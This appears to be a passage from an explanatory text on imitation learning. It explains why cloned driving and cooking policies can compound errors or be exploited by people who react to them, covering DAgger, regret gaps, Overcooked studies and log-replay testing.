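Keeping only the most likely of several samples would make rare behaviour rarer. This would reduce rudeness where few drivers are rude, but it would also remove the unusually patient driver, and it wouldn't correct a rude habit that most drivers share. Pearce and colleagues also tried guidance, a technique that image generators use to make a picture fit its description more closely. Guidance made the unusual choice of starting with the bottom burner more common. At the strongest setting, the policy made that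 choice in 25% of runs and completed four tasks in only 8%.

The most serious problem arises when two clones meet. Suppose that human pairs in the crossing game always coordinated, with the vehicle going first in half the rounds and the pedestrian in the rest. A clone of the drivers and a clone of the pedestrians would each go first half the time. Each would match its own recordings perfectly, but the two would choose independently of each other. The table uses the game's payoffs, ignores the cost of changing speed and assumes that the players score a total of 100 points when both wait.

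| Outcome | Probability | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| One goes and the other waits | 50% | 150 |
| Both go and collide | 25% | −250 |
| Both wait | 25% | 100 |

The expected total is 75 − 62.5 + 25 = 37.5 points, compared with 150 for pairs that always coordinate. The scores that Yang and colleagues list for each participant imply that real pairs averaged about 83 points, after the penalty for changing speed. The clones in this example choose only once, whereas players who can watch each other have a chance to avoid the collision.

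The main reply is that people rarely coordinate by luck. They use a cue, and a rich enough model can learn it if it is in the recorded state. Yang and colleagues found that each side went first more often when it had the better starting position or speed, both of which are in the recordings. Even when the starting conditions were identical, the vehicle was more likely to go first, so the players' roles were also a cue.

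A cue that people follow only some of the time does not fully solve the problem. If the vehicle goes first with probability *p* in some state, independent clones both go with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and both wait equally often. Their expected total is

150 − 450 *p*(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.9 this is 109.5 points, and the clones still collide in 9% of encounters. A less faithful pair of clones, each always taking the more common action for its role, would score 150, because the vehicle would always go and the pedestrian would always wait. At a 50/50 split neither action is more common, so the clones need a cue that the recordings do not contain.

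## Running the policy when its own errors change what it meets

A policy trained to imitate careful drivers learns only from the situations those drivers get into. If it steers slightly too far to the right, the next camera image shows the road from an angle that few recordings contain, so the policy is more likely to steer badly again. Researchers use the term "covariate shift" for this difference between the states in the training data and the states the trained policy encounters. Other people can cause it by behaving differently around the machine, but the policy's own errors can cause it even on an empty road.

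The policy's first error can be tiny. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) lists several ordinary causes, such as a network too small to reproduce everything the expert did, too few demonstrations, noisy sensors and delayed controls.

### How one mistake can spoil the rest of the run

A driving policy's mistake changes the next image it receives, unlike a photo-labeling program's mistake, which has no effect on the next photo. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the resulting total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

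Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). In states that the expert visits, the policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε. In the worst case, one wrong action takes it somewhere so unfamiliar that it pays 1 for that step and for every step afterwards. A first error at step *t* then costs T − *t* + 1. The chance that the first error comes at any particular step is at most ε, so the expected extra cost is at most

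ε[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2 ≈ εT²/2.

If the policy recovers at once, each error adds only 1 to the total loss, which is about εT. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100 steps, the total is about 0.1, compared with about 5 if the policy never recovers. Doubling the length to 200 steps doubles the first total to about 0.2 and quadruples the second to about 20.

A policy that is right on 99.9% of steps would look excellent in an open-loop test. But the crossing game runs at 20 steps per second, so about one in ten five-second stretches (100 steps) would contain an error.

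The bound describes the worst case. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) also gives a version that depends on how well the expert could recover from a mistake. The extra cost is at most *u*εT, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The error rate ε is measured in the states that the policy itself reaches, not those in the recordings.

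*u* is small for a van that has drifted 25 centimetres on an empty path, but it may be large for a car that has rolled onto a crossing in front of a child, even if the best possible driver takes over. Better training can make such errors rarer, but those that still happen will be just as hard to undo.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is to collect data in the states that the learner actually reaches. Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

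1. The expert performs the task, and the builder trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy runs, and the builder records the states it reaches, including the bad ones.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action he or she would have taken there.
4. The builder adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything.
5. The builder repeats steps 2 to 4 with the new policy.

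Early policies can be very poor, so the expert may share control at first. At each step, the system executes the expert's action with some probability, which shrinks from round to round, and otherwise the policy's. Santana points out that this switches between the two actions rather than averaging them.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A policy trained only to imitate a person's steering kept falling off the track however much data it had, because most of the training laps were nearly the same. With DAgger, which added about one lap of data per round, the policy almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

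In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The clone often got stuck against obstacles because the recordings contained no examples of getting free. DAgger's later rounds added such examples.

Around people, the states that most need labels are near-misses, and letting the policy produce them risks hurting someone. A kart can fall off a track repeatedly without that risk. Builders can use test tracks with dummies, but dummies don't react as people do, by stepping back, waving the car on or changing their minds. Simulated pedestrians can react, but only as realistically as their designers understood real ones.

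The labels are also hard to give. A driver normally brakes, feels the car slow, sees the pedestrian react and adjusts. Someone labelling a recording has to say how hard they would have braked at one instant, without feeling or seeing any response. Zare and colleagues note that frequent questions tire the expert and lead to inaccurate or late answers. A good driver might also reply that they would never have been two metres from a pedestrian at that speed, which is probably true but gives the policy no action to learn.

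Experts may also disagree about the right action. DAgger usually assumes each state has only one, but one driver may label a state "brake" and another may label it "carry on and clear the crossing". Both labels can be sensible, and a policy trained on them with squared error would again learn their average.

Some variants of DAgger make the expert's job more natural. In human-gated DAgger, the expert watches the policy and takes over when it enters a dangerous state, much as Guo and colleagues' operators did with their robots. Because the expert is then driving, the actions are more reliable than labels given afterwards, but someone has to watch constantly. ThriftyDAgger instead has the robot request help when a state is unfamiliar or risky, up to a limit the user sets. Still, an expert who takes over only when the car seems unsafe may not act until well after a cyclist has become frightened.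 From the resulting data, the car would learn to avoid crashes better than it learns to avoid scaring people.

### Whether longer tasks have to be harder

The quadratic bound gave researchers a reason to prefer methods such as DAgger to plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra's *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) showed that, under certain conditions, the guarantee for plain cloning need not get worse as the task gets longer.

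Their argument counts whole runs instead of single steps. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same state. In identical circumstances, the clone and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same whether one follows the expert's path or the clone's, so the calculation doesn't need to account separately for unfamiliar states. The clone loses reward relative to the expert only in runs with a disagreement, and then it loses at most R, the full range of the total reward.

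The remaining task is to limit the chance of any disagreement. Foster and colleagues do this for the log π training objective introduced at the start. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(expert) − J(clone) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / *n*,

where J is the average total reward, *n* is the number of recorded runs and |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from. The length T does not appear.

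For example, suppose a trip scores 1 if the car arrives without a collision and 0 otherwise, so that R = 1. With a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 recorded trips, the clone's success rate is at most 14 percentage points below the expert's. With 10,000 trips, it is at most 1.4 points below. This limit is the same for a one-minute trip and a one-hour trip, as long as the longer trip doesn't require a larger set of candidate policies. Longer recordings contain more examples, so the error rate per step can fall as the number of steps rises.

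The guarantee depends on several assumptions, and human behaviour strains most of them:

- **The clone must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly.** If the driver responds to a nod that the camera misses, it can't. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) calls the resulting error misspecification error, and notes that neither a better algorithm nor more computation can reduce it. Foster and colleagues add that, under one common way of measuring this error, its cost again grows with the length of the task.
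- **The expert must be deterministic.** When the expert's choices vary at random, the main part of the guaranteed error shrinks with the square root of *n*. Halving it then takes four times as many recordings instead of twice as many.
- **The total reward must stay within a fixed range.** If every step can earn up to one point, the bound grows in proportion to T. That is still better than T².
- **The policy must use the same parameters at every step.** Most modern networks do. A separate policy for each step would bring back the extra dependence on length.

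Foster and colleagues tested the theory on clones with the same network design as their experts, which makes the first assumption true. For a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the clones significantly worse. But in a simple language task that required closing brackets in the right order, longer sequences led to more errors. The researchers attribute this to the expert's policy becoming more complex as the sequences grew.

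They still expect asking the expert during training to often help in practice. In one of their constructed examples, the expert's first move is very complicated, but any mistake in it is easy to correct. Plain cloning has to learn the complicated move, while DAgger can learn the correction instead.

### When the clone can never match exactly

A language model can choose exactly the same word as a person, but a cloned driving policy is very unlikely to turn the wheel by exactly the same angle as the driver. If the driver turns it 3.17 degrees and the clone turns it 3.16, that counts as a disagreement in Foster and colleagues' argument, and this happens at almost every step. Their guarantee is then no longer useful, and the important question is whether the error of a hundredth of a degree fades or grows.

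Simchowitz and colleagues proved that it can grow exponentially, even in a stable system, where the effect of a small push fades if nobody interferes. Their proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. With one choice of numbers, and a clone that copies every demonstrated action correctly, each step multiplies a sideways deviation by

1.5 + *a* in the first system, and −0.875 + *a* in the second,

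where *a* is the strength of the clone's own correction. The expert knows which system it is in and uses *a* = −1.5 or *a* = 0.875, so any deviation disappears in one step. But the demonstrations contain no sideways deviations, so the clone has no evidence about which correction is right. The best compromise is *a* = −0.3125, and it makes the deviation about 19% larger at every step in both systems. One centimetre becomes 5.6 centimetres after ten steps and 31 after 20.

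Without any control, the deviation would have faded, because another part of the motion damps it. Copying the expert's demonstrated actions cancels the damping.

The result covers every method that learns only from such recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning without further practice. It applies to "simple" policies, which respond smoothly to the state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system is unstable on its own, more complicated policies also fail in the worst case.

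They also ran a simulated version of their stable system. As training went on, the clone's error on held-out recordings fell but its performance in the simulation got worse, so using that error to choose among versions of the clone would have led to a bad choice. Random actions did better than all the learned policies.

Simchowitz and colleagues point out that errors can grow in the same way even if the steering angle is divided into bins and the clone matches the expert's bin exactly, because rounding leaves a small difference between the two angles.

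| Result | Main conditions | Extra cost as the task gets longer |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Fixed error rate per step, no recovery | Grows with T² |
| Foster and colleagues | Exact match possible, deterministic expert, total reward in a fixed range | Need not grow |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions, simple policy, narrow demonstrations | Can grow exponentially, up to a ceiling |

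These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Ross and Bagnell take the error rate per step as given and calculate how much it could hurt performance. Foster and colleagues show that the error rate can fall as recordings get longer, if the clone can match the expert exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues study cases where an exact match isn't possible.

The exponential result is also consistent with the quadratic bound. With continuous actions, the clone differs from the expert at almost every step, so ε is close to 1 and εT²/2 is far more than T, the highest total loss possible. The loss from a tiny deviation can therefore grow exponentially without exceeding the bound.

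The crossing game, with its three speed choices, is closer to Foster and colleagues' setting, although its human players are not deterministic. Real steering and braking are closer to Simchowitz and colleagues' setting. Their proof shows that errors can grow exponentially, but not that this is common, and many robots trained by cloning work. The proof also suggests that a driver who rarely deviates may be a poor teacher, because their demonstrations contain little evidence about how to correct a deviation.

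### Looking less often, and disturbing the expert

Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain cloning avoids exponential error growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path and the expert reliably corrects deviations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two practical ways to remove this growth, each suited to a different kind of system.

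The first is action chunking, in which the policy plans a short sequence of actions and carries it out without looking at the state again. Chunking can stop a policy from switching plans. Zhang and colleagues show that, in a stable system, it also lets a deviation fade by itself during the chunk, because the policy isn't reacting to it with the wrong correction. Once the chunks are long enough, the total error over a run stays within a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the run is.

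The policy has to execute the chunk, not just predict it. If it plans eight actions but observes again after each one, the protection disappears. On a simulated task of hanging up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply. The chunks need not be very long, because the required length grows only logarithmically with the quantities that describe the system's stability.

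Robot arms often meet the stability condition because a separate low-level controller moves the arm to the position the policy outputs. Around people, chunking delays the policy's response to what they do. In the crossing game, a ten-step chunk lasts half a second, during which a vehicle at its top speed of 6 metres per second travels 3 metres without responding to the pedestrian. A separate emergency brake could interrupt the chunk, but it wouldn't help with smaller courtesies, such as slowing down when someone hesitates.

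For systems that are not stable on their own, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding noise while the expert demonstrates. The machine slightly alters each action before executing it, but records the action the expert intended. The expert then has to respond to the resulting deviations, so the recordings include small deviations and the right responses to them. Pomerleau got similar data by shifting camera images sideways, though his method needed a formula for the correct steering.

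Only some of the demonstrations should contain noise, because noise pushes the expert away from the normal path, and a policy trained only on noisy ones can learn that path less accurately. Zhang and colleagues' analysis also assumes that the expert can recover and that the system responds smoothly to small changes.

Unlike DAgger, this method requires no further input from the expert after the demonstrations. In a simulated running task, it performed about as well as more elaborate methods that repeatedly consult the expert. It is much less attractive on a busy street, where the builder would be nudging a driver's steering near real cyclists. Small nudges on a quiet road may be acceptable, but they teach only small recoveries, not what a considerate driver does after cutting someone off.

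### Training the policy to return

*Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) keeps the demonstrations unchanged and adds a penalty to the training objective for policies that let deviations grow. One of its tests involves two cars at an intersection.

Let *x* be the robot car's position, *y* the other car's position and *u* the expert's action. The car knows how its own controls affect its movement, but not how the other driver will respond. For each demonstrated state, training then minimises

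‖π(x, y) − u‖² + λ₁‖A₂‖ + λ₂ Σᵢ max(0, Re σᵢ(A₁)).

The first term is ordinary cloning with squared error. A₁ describes how the car's own deviation from the demonstrations changes over time. The eigenvalues of A₁ are σᵢ, and a positive real part means some deviation grows, so the last term penalises growth. A₂ describes how strongly a change in the other car's position affects the robot car, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the penalties.

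The middle term creates a trade-off. The easiest way to make A₂ zero is to ignore the other car, which would make the policy very stable but very dangerous. Mehta and colleagues recognise this conflict and rely on the cloning term to keep the car responsive. If a designer sets λ₁ too high, the car could follow its usual path well but fail to respond to anyone around it.

In the intersection test, two simulated drivers supplied the demonstrations, each trying to reach the other side while keeping away from the other car. Each demonstration contained 20 state-action pairs. Mehta and colleagues then ran 100 trials in each of three conditions: the same setup as in training, a simulated human who ignored the robot car, and a robot car that started from places outside its training data.

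Stable-BC had a lower average cost than plain cloning in all three. In one example, the plain clone got stuck in the middle of the intersection, while the Stable-BC car let the other driver pass and then crossed. But the "human" was a program with a simple goal, and the cost measured only progress and distance, so the result is weak evidence about real drivers.

In a second test, ten people each spent about two and a half minutes demonstrating air hockey by controlling a robot arm. With 15, 60 or 120 seconds of one person's data, Stable-BC hit the puck significantly more times in a row than plain cloning did. With 20 minutes of data pooled from all ten people, the two methods did about equally well, so the main benefit here was that the robot needed fewer demonstrations. A puck also moves by simpler rules than a pedestrian does, and Mehta and colleagues' guarantee for unknown surroundings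 requires those surroundings to stay fairly close to the training data.

### Long conversations

Language models also have to continue from their own mistakes, because everything they write becomes part of the text they read next. Ross and colleagues measured a small version of this effect with a program that read handwritten words letter by letter and used each guess to help with the next. The program identified 83.6% of letters when it had been trained with the previous letter always correct, and 85.5% when DAgger had trained it with its own guesses as the previous letters. A chatbot that gets worse over a long conversation may have the same problem. But users can also make the task harder by leaving out information or changing the request, and most chatbots have had reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so poorer answers late in a conversation don't show that imitation caused them.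 A clearer test would give a model the same conversation twice, once with its own earlier mistakes and once with them corrected, and compare its next replies.

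## Putting the policy among people who respond to it

A clone can encounter situations outside its training data without making any error of its own, because other people can change their behaviour in response to it. If pedestrians learn that a car brakes for everyone, some of them will no longer wait at the kerb.

Suppose that drivers on a busy road never slow down for pedestrians, so every recorded pedestrian waits for a gap. Because nobody steps out, the recordings never show a driver refusing to slow down. A clone can reproduce these drives exactly and still have no example of how a driver treats someone who steps out.

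### Value gap and regret gap

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) studies an adviser, such as a navigation app, that recommends an action to each of several people, who are free to ignore it. The adviser learns from recordings of an expert adviser. The same analysis applies to a car and a pedestrian on a road if the car always follows its policy and the pedestrian's habit of waiting is treated as advice the pedestrian can ignore.

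Let J(π) be a person's average total reward when everyone follows policy π. Let J(π, φ) be that person's reward after switching to some other behaviour φ while everyone else carries on as before. The value gap is

J(expert) − J(clone), for whichever person loses most.

The regret of a policy is the most that anyone could gain by switching:

R(π) = the largest value of J(π, φ) − J(π), over all people and all behaviours φ.

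The regret gap is R(clone) − R(expert). When it is zero, nobody has more to gain from changing their behavior than they did with the expert. A value gap of zero means that the clone serves everyone as well as the expert did, provided that nobody changes their behavior. Tang and colleagues prove that the two gaps are equal when there is only one agent, so the distinction matters only when there are other agents.

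They then split a person's gain from switching into three parts:

J(clone, φ) − J(clone) = [J(clone, φ) − J(expert, φ)] + [J(expert, φ) − J(expert)] + [J(expert) − J(clone)].

Suppose a pedestrian loses 10 seconds by waiting for a car to pass. If he steps out in front of a human driver, the driver keeps coming, and the pedestrian jumps back and loses 12 seconds in all. The clone has no data on pedestrians stepping out, but suppose it happens to stop, so that he loses no time.

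| Part of the sum | What it compares | Seconds gained |
|---|---|---|
| J(clone, φ) − J(expert, φ) | Stepping out in front of the clone, or of a driver | 0 − (−12) = 12 |
| J(expert, φ) − J(expert) | Stepping out in front of a driver, or waiting | −12 − (−10) = −2 |
| J(expert) − J(clone) | Waiting for a driver, or for the clone | −10 − (−10) = 0 |

Stepping out in front of the clone therefore gains 10 seconds, but stepping out in front of a driver gains nothing. The regret gap is therefore 10 seconds per crossing, or 200 seconds over 20 crossings, while the value gap is zero. Ordinary imitation reduces the last row. Training cannot change the middle row, which depends only on the expert, and the top row depends on states that the recordings do not contain.

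The clone might just as easily hold its speed where a real driver would have braked at the last moment. The regret gap would not rise, because people gain nothing by stepping out in front of such a car. The gap measures how easily people can take advantage of a policy, not how safe they are around it. A large negative number in the top row also matters for safety, because it means that the clone treats the person far worse than a driver would have.

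### A perfect copy with a large regret gap

Tang and colleagues prove that the regret gap can be nearly as large as the task is long, even if the clone visits the same states and takes the same actions exactly as often as the expert. Their example is a game of *H* steps for two players who share one score and choose among three actions:

1. At the start, the expert recommends action 1 to both players. This leads to a path on which nobody scores, and the clone gives the same advice all the way along it.
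2. If player 1 chooses action 2 instead, the players reach a fork that never appears in the recordings.
3. At the fork, the expert would recommend action 3 to both. Neither player could then reach the scoring path by disobeying alone.
4. The clone recommends action 1 to both. If player 1 chooses action 2 again, the players reach a path that pays 1 point per step for *H* − 2 steps.

The expert's regret is zero and the clone's is *H* − 2, which is 98 points in a 100-step game. More recordings would not help, because none of them would include the fork.

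The theorem shows that perfect imitation can leave the clone's behaviour completely undetermined in situations the recordings don't cover. In this game, the players share the score, so both gain from the disobedience. On a road, the pedestrian would gain at the expense of the car's passengers and everyone stuck behind them.

Tang and colleagues give two conditions under which a learner can keep the regret gap small. One is full coverage, where the expert visits every state with probability at least β. Plain cloning then has a regret gap of at most the order of ε*uH*/β, where ε is the copying error and *u* is again the largest loss that one wrong action can cause. But 1/β can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Reweighting the demonstrations removes the 1/β from this bound but still requires full coverage.

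The other condition is an expert who can answer questions. Tang and colleagues extend DAgger by letting each person deviate in every way under consideration and asking the expert what to do in the resulting states. Inverse reinforcement learning lets the policy practise without those answers, but its bound still contains 1/β because the policy learns where a deviation leads, not what the expert would do there. Tang and colleagues leave practical versions of their methods to future work. For a car, there are many possible deviations, and many of them are near-misses.

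### How far people can stray from the recordings

Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, calculate how many recordings a learner needs if it cannot question the expert. They study two players with opposite interests, and the answer depends on the ratio

C = (how often a player's best response leads to a state) / (how often the recordings include that state),

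taken for the worst state and for best responses to every possible policy. In the worst case, the learner needs a number of recordings at least proportional to C/*g*², where *g* is the largest gain from exploiting the clone that the builder will accept. If an exploiter would always reach some situation that occurs in one recorded run in 10,000, C is at least 10,000. If the situation never occurs in the recordings, C is infinite and no amount of data is enough.

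The example has only three states. In the first, player 2 chooses whether to go to the second, where nothing happens, or to the third, where the two players play a version of matching pennies, a game of secretly choosing heads or tails. An expert player 1 wins 1 point on average in the third state. Player 2 never goes there against the expert, so the recordings contain no examples of how the expert plays the game. Player 2 may therefore gain by going there against the clone.

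Freihaut and colleagues call such a move irrational because the expert would punish it. Stepping in front of a driver who may not stop is irrational in the same sense, but it becomes sensible when the driver is a clone that always stops.

Access to an expert who answers questions removes C from the requirement. However, the method's guarantee requires expert data that grows with the seventh power of the task's length, so it is not a practical way to train a car to drive.

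A neural network may do better than this theory suggests, because it can apply what it learned in one state to a similar one. For example, a driver who brakes for a dog in the road provides some evidence about what to do for a person. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in games with a certain linear structure, C can be replaced by a ratio based on the states' features, which may be much smaller. If all states had identical features, the ratio would fall to its minimum of 1, but the policy could not distinguish a pedestrian on the kerb from one in the road, so how similar two states' features are has to reflect how similar the right actions are.

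*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows that matching only the states the expert visits, and not the actions, can fail even with full coverage. In its example, the expert pair earns an average of two thirds of a point per step, while a copy that visits each state as often as the experts do loses 1 point per step.

They also prove that a builder cannot, in general, efficiently calculate even the smallest exploitability that a given copying error allows. The calculation is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game, a problem computer scientists do not expect to solve efficiently in general.

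There is a favourable case, in which every player's recorded choice is the best one whatever the others do. For *n* players, Bergerault and colleagues then prove that

the most anyone can gain by switching ≤ 2*n*ε*T*²,

where *T* is the effective length of the task and ε measures how far the copied action probabilities differ from the expert's in recorded states. With two players, *T* = 10 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is 400ε, so an ε of 0.0025 keeps the gain to 1 point out of a possible 20. The reason is simple. If each player's usual choice is best against anyone, it is also best against a clone, so nobody has a reason to leave the recorded states.

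Staying off a motorway is probably a pedestrian's best choice however any particular car drives. At an ordinary crossing, the best choice depends on what the driver does. In the crossing game, each player wants to go first if the other will wait, and to wait if the other will not. Bergerault and colleagues also cover intermediate cases, where a small copying error changes people's best responses only a little, but a builder would have to show that the road is one of them.

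### Ordinary people

These theorems assume that other people are strategic and self-interested, in effect that each person knows the policy and chooses whatever behaviour benefits them most under it. Tang and colleagues accept that the value gap can be a reasonable target when people are not strategic. Most pedestrians do not calculate their best response to a car, and many will keep waiting out of habit, politeness or fear. The regret gap is therefore an upper limit on people's extra incentive to change their behaviour, and does not predict what they will do.

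However, this lack of guidance does not depend on anyone's motives. A toddler who runs into the road puts the clone in a situation outside its training data, just as an opportunist does, and someone who steps back to wave the car through may do the same. People can also learn that a certain make of car always stops without knowing any game theory. A few crossings may be enough, or hearing about it from a friend who has tried it.

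People can also respond by being more accommodating than before. That may keep the encounter running smoothly, but the person does the extra work.

### Cooking with people

Experiments in the soup-making game Overcooked give some evidence about how real people respond. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simple version of the game, with five kitchens and a shared reward of 20 points per soup, for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). By then, self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself, had produced expert players of Go and StarCraft.

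Carroll and colleagues argued that this success would not carry over to teamwork, where a partner's mistakes lower the agent's own score. In one of their small examples, an agent in a competitive game expects 3 points but gets 7 because its opponent blunders. In the matching example with a shared score, an agent expects 8 points but gets 1 because its partner blunders.

For each kitchen, they recorded about 16 games between pairs of people and trained one clone on each half of the data. One clone was available for training other agents, and the other stood in for a person in tests. The table shows how the main agents did with this stand-in.

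| Agent | How it learned | Result with the simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Practised with itself | Far worse than with itself |
| Clone | Copied people | Usually between the other two |
| Human-aware | Practised with a clone of people | Best of the three |

Each of sixty people then played all five kitchens with one agent. The human-aware agent scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, and in some cases it did significantly better with a person than two people did together. The clone was not tested with people in this study, so its middle ranking comes from games with another clone. The clones tended to get stuck, for example by walking into each other, until the researchers added a rule that made them move at random.

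The self-play agents had developed rigid habits. In the ring-shaped kitchen, they usually went round in only one direction and kept colliding with people going the other way until the people moved aside. People also learned to stay out of the corner that a self-play agent carried its soup through. Carroll and colleagues think self-play did less badly with real people than with the simulated one because real people could adapt. A team's score can therefore make an agent look more cooperative than it is, because the score also reflects people's efforts to work around the agent.

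The human-aware agent learned with a partner that never changed, so it could not learn to use people's ability to adapt. That partner was also a clone, and Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) point out in *Optimal Behavior Prior* that reinforcement learning tends to exploit a clone's errors by steering it into situations that human pairs seldom reach. In their tests across many kitchens, agents that had practised with plain clones did worse with simulated people than self-play agents did. Practice worked best with clones that had started as skilled self-play agents and then learned from human data, because these clones could already cook.

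Carroll and colleagues considered whether practising with a clone might have helped simply by exposing the agent to more varied situations. They thought this unlikely, but recent work makes variety look more important. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained an agent without human demonstrations. They first produced a group of partners by self-play across thousands of computer-generated kitchens, and kept early, intermediate and fully trained versions of each. A new agent then practised with all of them in varied kitchens. It also had to predict the next state, which is hard to do without anticipating what the partner will do.

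In a trial, 73 people played with this agent and five others in one of two kitchens. The new agent had the highest average score in both kitchens, although it had never trained in either. People also rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. In one example from play with other agents, it put its onion in the nearer pot if its partner was skilled. With a weak partner, it used the pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would get made.

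This is good evidence that an agent can learn to adapt to people without copying them. It does not show that human data are useless, because the human trial did not include a clone or an agent trained with one. Both cooks wanted the same soups, so people had no reason to take advantage of the agent the way a pedestrian might with a car.

### Testing with people who cannot react

Before using a driving policy on public roads, developers usually test it with log replay, in which the policy drives a simulated car while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. This test is only partly closed-loop, because the car's actions change where it goes but not what other people do. *NuPlan* (2021), a driving benchmark, therefore separates "non-reactive" tests from "reactive" ones, in which the other vehicles respond to the car.

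Testing a car against replayed recordings hides the failure that Tang and colleagues describe. A pedestrian who waited in the recording waits again whatever the car does, so no pedestrian in the simulator can discover that the car always stops. The test therefore measures something close to the value gap, and an exact copy of the recorded driver passes it.

Replay also creates crashes that would not happen if the other vehicles could react. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran four driving policies through 656 matched episodes, once with replayed traffic and once with vehicles that could brake for the tested car. Collisions that were not the tested car's fault fell from 195 with replayed traffic to 9 with vehicles that could brake. Nearly all of the 195 were rear-end collisions, typically because a recorded vehicle drove into the tested car after it had slowed down. Collisions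 that were the tested car's fault rose from 113 to 139, but this difference could be due to chance.

Replay is still used in both testing and training. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses reactive traffic for training but replay for testing, because replay is repeatable and keeps errors in the simulated traffic from affecting the score. *DriveMLP* (2026) uses replay for training too. Its reward relies on the recorded driver's path, which would no longer be a valid guide if other road users behaved differently.

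The results of reactive tests depend heavily on how the simulated people behave. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced traffic governed by a simple car-following rule with traffic trained on recordings. The table gives scores out of 100 on difficult scenarios.

| Driver | Rule-based traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, which follows written rules | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF, which learned by imitation | 60.3 | 73.4 |
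| The recorded human drive | 68.8 | 85.9 |

The rule-based planner led the imitator by 15 points in one test and trailed it by 6 in the other. The learned traffic was more realistic by several measures, so the ranking from the test that used it is probably the better guide. But the learned traffic imitates people who were responding to human drivers, so it may be just as poor at showing how people would respond to the tested car.

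Pedestrians are harder still to simulate. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes a version of nuPlan that replays the recorded movements of pedestrians and cyclists even in its reactive mode, because their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". Li and colleagues do simulate pedestrians who react. In their model, the chance that a pedestrian steps into the road within a short time Δ*t* is 1 − exp(−λΔ*t*), where λ depends on factors including the gap in traffic, how long the pedestrian has waited and whether the car is yielding.

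They estimated most of these effects from real recordings, but examples of yielding were so rare that they had to choose the size of the effect of yielding themselves. That estimate matters most for a car that yields more than human drivers do. Pedestrians in the model also have no memory of earlier cars, so they cannot learn over a month that one fleet always stops.

For a more demanding test based on the definition of regret, a tester could freeze the driving policy and use reinforcement learning to train a simulated pedestrian to cross as quickly as possible over many encounters. The time the pedestrian saves, compared with waiting, estimates the policy's regret without recordings of people stepping out. This estimate might be too high, because a trained pedestrian can find tricks that real people wouldn't try. To turn it into a regret gap, the tester would also need to know how human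 drivers treat people who step out. To test safety, the tester should add simulated pedestrians who step out even when it saves no time, as children sometimes do.

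## Inferring people's goals from what they do

A car trained to copy recorded drivers has little basis for choosing a response when a pedestrian does something that no pedestrian in the recordings did. If the car also had a model of what those drivers were trying to achieve, it could use that to work out a response. Inverse reinforcement learning aims to infer such goals from the demonstrations.

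### Why a goal can carry over

Suppose a company trains a policy to imitate recordings of careful car drivers, then installs it in a loaded lorry. The policy brakes where a car would brake, so the lorry stops too late. If the company instead infers from the same recordings that drivers try hard to avoid coming within two metres of a pedestrian, it can give that goal to a planner with a model of the lorry's brakes. The planner will start braking earlier, although nobody in the recordings drove a lorry.

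*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues more generally that a reward function, as a compact description of what someone wants, can remain useful to a different agent or in states the expert never encountered. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add that a machine with the right goal can outperform the people it learned from, and that a reward function is easier to interpret than a policy. For example, if the pedestrian's delay has a weight of zero, an inspector can see that in a short list of weights but not in a large neural network.

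### From recordings to a plan

The method usually has four steps:

1. The builder chooses features, which are measurable things that people may care about, such as the car's delay, the pedestrian's delay and the distance between them.
2. The builder assumes a rule for how people turn goals into actions.
3. An algorithm searches for the reward function that best explains the recorded actions under that rule.
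4. A planner finds the policy that earns the most of this reward.

The third step of inverse reinforcement learning often maximises the same sum of log π(a | s) as behavioural cloning. But it is limited to policies that the assumed rule would produce from some reward function, whereas cloning allows any policy the network can represent.

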